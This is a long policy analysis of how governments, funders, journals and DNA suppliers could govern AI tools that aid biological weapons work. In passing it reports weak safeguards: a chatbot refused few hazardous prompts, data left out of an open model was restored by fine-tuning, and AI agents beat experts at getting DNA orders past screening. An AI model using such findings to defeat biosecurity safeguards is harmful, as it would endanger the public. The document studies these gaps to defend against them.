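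The available evidence suggests that registration has done little to strengthen biological safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused very few of the hazardous prompts in the BioTIER test, although DeepSeek's own service in China may filter more than the open model. The registration rules apply to services for people in China, so they don't cover what someone abroad does with a downloaded Chinese model.

China could impose stricter rules through its existing chatbot assessments. If the Cyberspace Administration added a biological test, it could refuse to register a chatbot that failed. An American regulator would need a new law to do the same. China could therefore act faster, but the same officials also decide which political opinions a chatbot may express, and a company has little chance of challenging them.

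### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, binds almost every country. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on the agent's purpose and applies however it was made, so it would cover a pathogen designed by an AI model. The convention also requires governments to ban such work within their territory.

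The Biological Weapons Convention has no body to check that its members comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with its own inspectors, but negotiations on something similar for biology collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The Soviet Union showed the danger of relying on trust early on, when it joined the convention but ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme anyway.

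Inspections would be difficult even if countries agreed to them, because work on vaccines and weapons overlaps so much. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the declaration unexpected. NTI welcomed the declaration and pointed to its own work on using machine learning to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

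AI could plausibly help inspectors search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden biological weapons programme. Most alarms would be false, as with the classifiers that check chatbot questions, and someone would have to visit the laboratories to find out which were real. The convention gives nobody the right to make those visits. Such a system would monitor governments and their laboratories, so it would do little about an individual using a chatbot.

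### Amodei's appeal to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei spoke by video and asked the council to begin with narrow agreements, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three proposals:

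1. Countries should make narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They should build systems for evaluating advanced models and verifying that others keep their commitments.
3. They should adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of AI incidents that matter for global security.

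The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons, whatever tools people use to make them. A new ban on AI-made ones would therefore change little, which is the main reason it would be easy to support. A new agreement could still be useful if it required governments to regulate the models, for example by making developers test them for biological risk.

Verification would add much more, since the convention has always lacked it. A model is in one respect easier to inspect than a country's laboratories, because a small team can ask it the same questions and compare the answers. But inspectors would need the version without safeguards, and they would have to trust that the developer really used that version. Governments would also hesitate to let foreign inspectors record exactly where a national company's model gives dangerous help with a virus.

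The other speakers differed over who should make the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called for licensing the most advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Russia's representative said that each country should decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. In terms that commit China to very little, its ambassador called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight.

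The American position matters most because the United States is home to most of the leading AI developers and can veto a Security Council resolution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). American opposition makes a binding UN agreement unlikely for now, even on a subject as uncontroversial as biological weapons.

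Smaller agreements have a better chance. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. Borenstein and Peltz also report that the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. For biology, the value of such notices would depend on what counts as an incident. A warning sent only after an outbreak would come too late to be much use, so the definition would need to include serious attempts at misuse that a developer had caught in time.

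## Who should control biological AI tools and the data they learn from?

Most of the rules described so far assume that a dangerous model belongs to a large company that runs it on its own servers. But biological AI tools often come from university laboratories that publish the code, data and weights. To control these tools, a government would have to reach many scientists, either directly or through the funders, journals and databases they depend on.

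Researchers have made four main proposals. A government agency could review the riskiest models before release. Scientists could restrict access to the most dangerous data, and developers could check who uses their tools. Policymakers could agree in advance how to respond when tools gain particular abilities.

### Why rules for chatbots fit badly

Laws on leading AI models usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, and biological tools are small. Even Evo 2, one of the largest, is far below the threshold in California's law.

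Chatbot safeguards don't transfer well to biological AI tools, because a sequence, unlike a written request, reveals little about the user's intent. Refusal tests such as BioTIER don't apply to tools that accept only sequences.

The companies' capability thresholds also fit biological tools poorly, because several are defined by how much a model would help a novice. Biological tools mostly help people who already know what to ask and can judge the result, although chatbots that can operate these tools are making that less true.

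University laboratories also lack the staff. OpenAI has a committee that reviews safety reports, while the only person who understands an academic tool may be a doctoral student who leaves the following year. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, note that developers have had few resources for working out whether a tool is risky or what to do if it is. Many tools add little or nothing to biosecurity risk, so regulating all of them would waste a lot of effort.

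### Reviewing only the riskiest models

*AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024 by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed a law that would cover only a few models. Many developers had already signed a voluntary promise to evaluate their models for dangerous abilities before release. The article argued that the promise wasn't enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard tests to use. It pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary promises alone to keep laboratory work with live Ebola virus safe.

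Under the proposal, a federal agency would evaluate a model before release if it met either of these descriptions:

- The developer used a very large amount of computation, for example more than 10^26 operations, and trained the model on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures.
- The developer used less computation but trained the model on especially sensitive data that aren't widely available, such as new data linking viruses' genes to traits that matter in a pandemic.

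The agency would test whether the model could plausibly help make a pathogen more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity and medicines. Some of these tests would be dangerous to run in a laboratory, so evaluators could use harmless substitutes, such as checking whether an AI-controlled robot can make a benign virus without help. They would set the thresholds beforehand, perhaps based on the share of steps that AI has fully automated.

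Officials would start by presuming that a model should be open. If the model did badly, the agency could limit access to it or require the developer to offer it only through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets people send queries to a model without having a copy. The rules would apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants.

Evo 2 would probably have escaped this review. It is far below the computing threshold, and its developers used public data and left out the viruses that infect people. The lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's order would have covered it. The 10^26 threshold is so high that, for now, the description of sensitive data determines nearly alone which models are reviewed. That may be right, because sensitive data seem to be a better sign of danger than size.

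Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, in their Belfer Center report (2026), would go further. They want a federal body to be able to regulate models that fall below the general computing thresholds but have strong biological abilities or were trained on biological data. Taken literally, the data criterion would cover almost every biological tool, including those for breeding wheat, so the agency would have to narrow it considerably.

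A US law would have reached most of the leading developers in 2024. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications describing biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computation. But Chan and colleagues cite a newer count of tools across 76 countries, so a law in one country would probably miss many of the smaller tools.

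### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Developers can also reduce the risk themselves by choosing what data a model learns from. Although no law required it, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi.

Excluding viral data from training had a clear effect at first. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The protein model ESM3 also became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks when its developers excluded viral proteins. The same gaps would make both models less useful for designing vaccines.

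The protection has not held up well in open-weight models. Some of the same researchers found that a modified Evo 2 was better than the original at predicting the sequences of human viruses outside its training data and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Other scientists had restored some of the first Evo model's missing knowledge within weeks of its release, although they worked on a harmless family of viruses.

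These results concern prediction, and they don't show that anyone could use a modified model to design a working human virus. But they suggest that leaving data out of an open model mainly delays people who have the skill to modify it. Leaving data out should work better when the developer keeps the weights private, since outsiders then can't freely retrain the model.

### Grading the data

If a model's abilities depend so much on its data, a government could control the data instead of the model. In 1975, geneticists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference. At a meeting for the conference's 50th anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield and colleagues have since developed a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and *Science* published a version of it in February 2026.

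| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users | Records of use, alerts about unusual behaviour, limits on how fast people can take data |
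| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as contagiousness and resistance to medicines, for virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose | The same, plus a secure computing environment and decoy data |
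| BDL-4 | What makes some variants more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural viruses, for families that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed advance screening | The same, plus facial recognition and a full record of the data's origins |

The BDL names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unconnected. An experiment in a level-2 laboratory could produce data at BDL-3 or BDL-0.

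In the secure environments at the top two levels, scientists send their code to the data instead of receiving a copy of it, and only results that have passed a check can leave. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English patients' health records this way. For the most hazardous data, scientists also couldn't take away the weights of a model they had trained, since those weights would contain much of what the model had learned from the data.

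Some of the other safeguards aren't ready. Hidden marks may not survive editing or laboratory work, and data may be impossible to conceal throughout an analysis. Alerts about unusual behaviour will produce false alarms until somebody establishes what normal use looks like.

### Who would run the data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the detailed rules, specifying which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. The process would work like this:

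1. Before collecting data, the lead scientist decides which level applies, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
2. A committee at the institution, or one for the region, reviews that decision within a guaranteed time.
3. For some of the more worrying kinds of experiment, the Board or a smaller group of its members does the review.
4. A scientist or a committee that disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

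The guaranteed review time and the right of appeal are meant to address problems with how NIH handles requests for human genetic data. Its committees can take months to review a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or seem to target research that officials dislike. Applicants often have no practical way to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how many days a review should take.

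They also want a body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. NIH is the world's largest funder of basic research, so it is awkwardly placed to regulate that research. They would still accept temporary rules from NIH if Congress were slow to act.

During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it. This exception is essential because vaccine makers can't wait for a committee while a new virus is spreading. It would be hard to apply at the start of an outbreak, when nobody knows whether a few unexplained cases will become an epidemic. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (Turner, 2026) calls this a "genuine tension" between sharing data quickly and controlling it.

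The plan has two larger limits. It covers only newly created data, not the viral genomes already in public databases. It also assumes that to learn the most dangerous things, a model needs experimental data on what viruses do. Several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if that approach keeps improving.

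Even so, this seems the most promising of the four proposals. Anyone can rent computing power and download code, but experiments on dangerous viruses are slow and expensive, and a few laboratories hold most of the data on pathogens. Good controls on a few new datasets could also make it safer to publish models openly, because it would be harder to get the data needed to make an open model dangerous.

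### Grading the tools and checking their users

Carter and Butchello propose controlling the tools. Their framework has four risk levels, and the checks depend on the level and on whether a user gets a copy of the model or only sends it queries.

| Risk level | Example | Who could download the full model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
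| 2, low | Learns from sequences across many forms of life, with no laboratory tests of its output | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus so that it avoids existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to confirm what variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

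An *identifiable, legitimate user* has a working e-mail address or phone number and a connection to a suitable institution or group. To confirm a reason for access, the developer would also call the person or check a government identity document, and look for publications or other evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the developer would require proof such as a grant document, or confirmation from a colleague at the same institution.

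Suppose a university group trains a tool on the public Protein Data Bank to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and chemists use it to improve the enzymes in washing powder. The group would first compare the tool with Carter and Butchello's list of ways people could misuse different kinds of biological tools. None of the listed misuses closely fits a general shape predictor.

Next, the group would consider three things that can raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many kinds of organism. Only the last applies. The tool closely resembles the level 1 example, so the group could publish everything under an ordinary open-source licence without having to check anyone.

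The answer could change if the group developed the tool further. A larger version that designed new proteins for many purposes would probably be at level 2. Anyone could still use it on the group's website, but only people with a suitable affiliation could download it. If the group then made some of the proteins and showed that they worked, the level might rise again.

Evo 2 closely resembles the example at level 2, and it arguably belongs higher because some viruses designed with Evo models have worked in the laboratory. Anyone can download Evo 2, although the framework would have required people to identify themselves first.

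Experts would also disagree about how to grade the washing-powder tool. Chan and colleagues put protein design and structure in one "moderate" category, and would raise the rating if the user could order DNA, worked inside a sensitive institution or let the system run experiments by itself. Carter and Butchello agree that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight, but they assume in their four levels that the tool exists only on a computer. Developers need one agreed way of grading tools, or they will be tempted to choose whichever gives the lowest level.

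### Why an API makes a difference

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. If even the number or pattern of someone's queries looks unusual, the developer can ask for more identification or withhold an answer. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* also suggests attaching to each design a digitally signed record of how it was made, which companies that sell DNA could use to judge a customer's intentions.

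Once people have copies of a tool, its developer has little control over it beyond the licence. Carter and Butchello want licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 to forbid any further sharing. Such a licence might deter a professor with a career to protect but not someone planning an attack, and nobody can recall a file that has leaked onto the internet.

Some companies already combine the two kinds of access. EvolutionaryScale offers its full ESM3 model through an API and lets academics download a smaller version. This is a sensible compromise for a company with paying customers, but few university groups could afford to run such a service.

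### Agreeing on responses in advance

Grades become outdated as tools improve, so RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) proposes an "if-then" system. It identifies hazardous capabilities that biological tools might gain, sets a risk threshold for each, and links each capability to policy responses, including preparations that officials can make before a tool reaches the threshold.

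Under a hypothetical rule of this kind, if independent testers found that a tool could reliably predict which variants of a dangerous virus would resist a vaccine, funders would stop paying for open releases of similar tools, and hosting services would start checking users. Everyone would know the rule before the tool was built, and a government wouldn't have to spend a year arguing about what to do.

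According to Lee and colleagues, no existing system ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and current rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises a 2025 workshop in Paris where about 25 experts strongly favoured specific triggers with responses agreed beforehand. Panjabi's triggers, described earlier, include an order for a worrying AI-generated sequence.

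That trigger may come too late for an open tool, because people will already have copies. An if-then system would work better with earlier warning signs, and new data are one of the best. If a laboratory plans to collect a large dataset on how mutations change a dangerous virus, officials have months or years to prepare for the models trained on it.

An if-then plan also needs a public body to test whether tools have reached its thresholds. Without one, nobody would start the plan's responses, however good they are. The developers of a risky tool have little reason to announce that it has reached a threshold, and no public body is now responsible for testing biological tools from around the world.

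### What these controls could cost science

The tools and data that most need protection are also some of the most useful. Owens notes that RAND's earlier roadmap would put controls on tools and data that underlie some of the most promising recent progress in medicine. Scientists who can't see a model's weights or data will find it harder to check a published claim, fix a mistake or adapt the model to a neglected disease. If a project needs separate approvals for its data, its tool and its experiments, three short delays could together set a doctoral student back a year.

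Careful rules can reduce this harm. Carter and Butchello count peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for access. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most biological data completely open. Delay is still the best argument against the stricter levels, partly because committees tend to become more cautious over time and nobody sees the discoveries they prevent.

Turner, who serves on promotion committees at the University of Virginia, raises a more practical problem. These committees reward academics for publications, open-source code and open weights, and it took years to persuade them to value software at all. Most wouldn't give similar credit for a tool with restricted access, so a young scientist who restricted one would be taking a career risk to reduce a danger that may never materialise. Turner likes the NTI framework but doubts that it will catch on in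 the academic laboratories that develop most of the latest models.

Money is another obstacle, because someone has to pay for servers, software updates, lawyers to write licences, and staff to check users for as long as the tool is available. Big American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could manage this, but smaller organisations struggled with the costs. The Belfer Center report recommends that the federal government build a shared platform to host tools, verify users and monitor what they do.

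However, a shared American platform might deter scientists elsewhere. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about trust, and one pointed out that researchers may not want to identify themselves if their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. An international organisation might be a better host. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already promised a platform with broad and fair access to its own biological AI tools.

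Checks on legitimacy also favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A virologist at Oxford can show a familiar e-mail address and a long list of publications, while an equally good one at a new institute in Malawi may have neither. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria and a person to make the decision, and one wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user. These measures seem important for safety as well as fairness, because an outbreak may start where scientists have the least access.

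Open release doesn't give everyone equal access, though. Anyone may download Evo 2, but running it takes expensive computers and the right skills. A free API with a simple website could help the scientist in Malawi more than the model's weights would. For low-risk tools, it's probably best to offer both.

### What funders, journals and repositories could enforce

Funders have the most useful influence before a tool is built. They could require applicants to assess a new model's risk and plan its release, and pay for hosting if the model needs it. Carter and Butchello recommend cheap or free computing for developers who follow suitable access procedures. They also want funders to pay for standard licences and a public method for grading risk, so that each laboratory doesn't have to invent its own.

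A funder could enforce all this by withholding the next payment. But funders can only influence people who want their money, and companies develop a growing share of biological models. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the law to also cover privately funded work in both of their proposals.

Most journals require authors to make data and tools openly available, which often discourages scientists from restricting access to the few that are risky. Editors could accept controlled access in these few cases and ask authors to explain how they assessed the danger. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS set a precedent when they arranged graded access to some of the data and tools from a study in *Science* of whether AI could disguise dangerous sequences from DNA suppliers' checks.

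But journals usually act too late to prevent a release. Evo 2's developers posted their paper and made the model available in February 2025, but *Nature* didn't publish the paper until 2026. A journal could still refuse a paper whose authors had carelessly released a dangerous tool. Refusing it wouldn't undo the release, but the threat of refusal might change what other scientists do.

Data repositories could do the most to put the data levels into practice. GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to register with an institutional e-mail address and accept its terms. NIH lets people work with the most sensitive human genetic data only in the cloud and limits what they can download. The Belfer Center report recommends extending NIH's system to a wider range of biological data used to train AI, with a standard credential so that trusted researchers don't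 have to prove who they are to every database.

Scientists had more than 1,700 biological databases available in 2019, so a strict repository could lose its depositors to a more relaxed one. Funders and journals could prevent this by naming the repositories that scientists must use for data above BDL-0. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since scientists anywhere can copy a dataset that is open in one country.

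Some American politicians want to restrict biological data partly because of competition with China. In June 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced legislation to make such data a strategic national resource, and the Belfer Center report suggests that the Commerce Department consider export controls on some training data. A rule designed to compete with China could deny data to a Chinese cancer researcher but allow it to an American with a dangerous project, so it would be a poor substitute for checks based on risk.

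Universities could help with little new money. They could tell promotion committees to give a responsibly restricted tool the same credit as an open one, which would answer much of Turner's objection. They could also review projects as they develop. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-stage institutional review to biological AI: identify the risks, weigh them against the benefits, then decide and keep reviewing the decision. Hattab acknowledges that experts still disagree about how much these tools lower the barriers to misuse.

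A government may conclude that some tools will spread whatever it does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes restricted access as one option for the most advanced biological tools, but adds that Britain may also need to prepare society to live with wide access to them. That would mean spending on measures such as disease surveillance and faster vaccines, which would also help against natural outbreaks. For tools that are already public, such preparation is probably the only option left.

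## Could the bodies that oversee pathogen research and DNA orders do part of the work?

Anyone can download Evo 2, but making what it designs takes a laboratory and usually synthetic DNA. Universities and federal agencies have reviewed risky experiments for decades, and many DNA suppliers already check what their customers order. These checks apply whichever model helped with the design, including an open model that its developer no longer controls.

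### Who reviews a risky experiment

In the United States, four kinds of reviewer may look at an experiment with a pathogen:

| Reviewer | What triggers a review | Who has to comply | Does it cover purely computational work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Institutions with NIH money for such work | No |
| Institutional review entity | A chance that research will make a biological agent more dangerous | Institutions with federal life-science funding | Only if the plan includes making or modifying the agent |
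| Funding agency, advised by a federal panel | The same, in a proposal the agency may fund | Applicants for federal money | Only if the plan includes making or modifying the agent |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Holding, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin | Anyone in the country, whoever pays | No |

The most local reviewer is the biosafety committee, which a university must have if it takes NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material (DNA or RNA that people have combined or made artificially). NIH's rules then apply to all such work there, even if a company pays for it. Low-risk experiments are exempt or need only a notification, but riskier ones can't begin until the committee approves them.

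Since June 2025, NIH has published the committees' membership lists and expected institutions to post the committees' minutes, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers. No leading AI developer publishes minutes of the meetings where it decides whether to release a model. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its current rules with a policy that covers a wider range of biohazards. Public comments closed on 19 October, and the policy is still a draft.

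The Federal Select Agent Program has the strongest powers. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it, and it covers several dozen of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before it can hold one, and has to accept FBI background checks on its staff and inspections. Breaking the rules can be a crime. But the programme regulates only physical material from its list, so it doesn't cover a computer file that contains a virus's genome.

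The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding *dangerous gain-of-function research*, meaning work that could seriously damage society by, for example, making a biological agent more harmful or contagious, helping it resist vaccines or medicines, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct one. Agencies may fund research that only has the potential to produce such a result, but it needs extra review.

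Suppose a university virologist uses an AI tool to predict how an animal virus might change to escape a vaccine, then wants to make one of the predicted variants to see whether the vaccine still works. The process would go like this:

1. Before applying for money, the virologist decides whether the project meets either definition and signs a statement to that effect. Weakening a vaccine's protection is one of the listed results, so this project probably needs review.
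2. The university's review entity, which has at least five expert members with no stake in the work, helps the virologist weigh the risks and benefits. A designated official certifies the application.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal, the virologist and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single federal panel, the Independent Third-Party Review Body, studies the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
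5. The agency decides whether to pay. If it does, the university checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed the line, the virologist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

This process begins with scientists judging their own work, much as AI developers do, but the federal panel can audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If a statement is deliberately false, the institution can lose its federal research money and become ineligible for more life-science funding for up to five years.

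Privately funded work is the main gap. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report their privately funded gain-of-function research every year, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The July policy replaced one from 2024, which had combined oversight of dual-use research with oversight of pathogens altered in ways that could make them cause a pandemic. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

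The 2024 policy is therefore no longer in force, but the executive order is. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* explains that the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) notes that this affects projects NIH flagged in June 2025.

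The federal panel was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's list, which includes notices from mid-November, still describes the NIH projects as paused. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. However, the CITI Program, which trains researchers to follow such rules, points out that two parts of the policy are inconsistent about which institutions need one.

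Some of the paused projects may be too dangerous to fund, but others may be useful vaccine research that has waited almost a year and a half for review. Anyone who wants to send AI models to the same reviewers should first make sure those reviewers can handle their current workload.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

In the example above, nobody would have to review the virologist's predictions. The July policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Biosafety committees and the Select Agent Program also oversee physical material, so a university group could train a powerful biological AI tool and publish its weights without any of the four reviewers assessing it.

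Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes one small step towards filling this gap. The White House science office will bring agencies together to monitor developments in AI and biology, including computational research. But the policy doesn't give this group the power to stop a project or a release.

For ordinary research, review committees can sensibly wait until someone plans an experiment. Biologists run huge numbers of computations, most of which come to nothing, and a committee that had to approve each one would have little time left for the dangerous experiments. Waiting works less well for a tool that its makers share, because some of the people who download it will work where no committee reviews experiments.

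### Reviewing a project and reviewing a product

These bodies have experience with pathogens that most AI regulators lack. The federal panel is supposed to include experts in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, vaccines and law enforcement, among other fields. The policy's list includes cybersecurity but not AI, although the panel can add other specialists.

The July policy also relies less on lists of pathogens than its predecessors did. It starts from what the research might do to a biological agent, and Pannu and colleagues wanted testers to approach AI models the same way. A reviewer who asks whether an experiment could help a virus evade immunity could ask much the same question about a model's answers.

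A biosafety committee normally reviews one project, with a named scientist, a known laboratory and a stated purpose. It can change the experiment, visit the laboratory and return a year later. A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has a huge number of users, most of whom will never explain why they asked a question. To judge the model, a reviewer needs uplift studies, refusal tests and estimates of how often safeguards fail, and biosafety committees have little experience with any of these.

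The timetable is another problem. A 90-day review is reasonable for a project that will last several years, but it would be long for a model that its developer may replace within months. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A federal panel could spend longer on the most worrying models, but it would need its own testing staff and would have to review updates as well.

The reviewers also have little leverage over AI companies, because their main power is over federal research money. It would therefore be better to use the reviewers' expertise than to adopt their review process. CAISI, for example, could ask members of the federal panel to write test questions and grade a model's answers. Institutions could also ask scientists to declare when an AI tool designed the agent they want to make, which would show reviewers how quickly such designs are reaching the laboratory.

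### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Synthesis screening is closer to product regulation. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. A few years later, private organisations developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily, before the federal government published its own guidance.

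Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium because it wants to develop a diagnostic test.

1. *Sequence check.* Software compares the order with known sequences. Under the 2024 screening framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, the supplier looks for stretches that match a regulated pathogen or toxin better than anything else. A stretch doesn't count if an unregulated organism has exactly the same one, since harmless and dangerous species share many genes. The laboratory's order would probably raise a flag.
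2. *Customer check.* The supplier confirms who is buying and whether they have a good reason. HHS (2023), the US health department, says in its guidance that people without a "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose" shouldn't get genetic material that could contribute to harm.
3. *Follow-up.* The supplier asks questions about the flagged order, and might contact the university's biosafety officer. If the answers are satisfactory, it sends the DNA and keeps a record. If they aren't, it refuses the order and tells the authorities.

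AI companies have built similar checks for chatbots, with classifiers that screen content, trusted access programs for customers, and investigators who look into suspicious accounts. A DNA supplier's job is easier in some ways, because its customers have to give a delivery address and can usually wait a day while an employee looks into a flagged order.

Screening and AI safeguards also depend on each other. Liu and colleagues found that AI agents beat the median human expert on a test of getting DNA orders past screening. Software that looks for known sequences may also miss AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing in nature. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

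### Who has to screen now

No federal law requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Instead, the government tells federally funded scientists which suppliers they may use. Under the current rules, suppliers mostly self-certify that they comply. In October 2026, the minimum order length covered by these rules fell from 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to 50.

The policy of 5 November will replace self-declaration with outside checks. NIH-funded scientists must be using approved suppliers for synthetic DNA by 13 July 2027 and for benchtop machines that make DNA by 11 October 2027. Until then, the old rules remain in force.

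NTI explains that, besides writing the standards, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and will test the screening systems for weaknesses by trying to defeat them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers will have to keep screening records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

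A supplier whose screening system fails NIST's test can lose its federally funded customers, so NIST will have more influence over DNA suppliers than its AI centre, CAISI, has over AI developers.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises expert reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA, which *Science* gathered. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but thought that the minimum length left a gap and that biosafety officers would have much more to do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines, but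 doesn't require them to.

### The bills in Congress

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), a Senate bill introduced by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover private buyers too. It hasn't advanced since January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, and that audits and attempts to defeat the screening would check whether it works. The bill would also order a review of the government's biosecurity powers.

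A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses*. Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass a single law early in the next Congress. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years.

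Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually wide support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and major American DNA suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. The suppliers' support is more significant, because they would have to do the screening, while the AI companies would bear little of the cost. Responsible suppliers now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks, and a law would remove that advantage.

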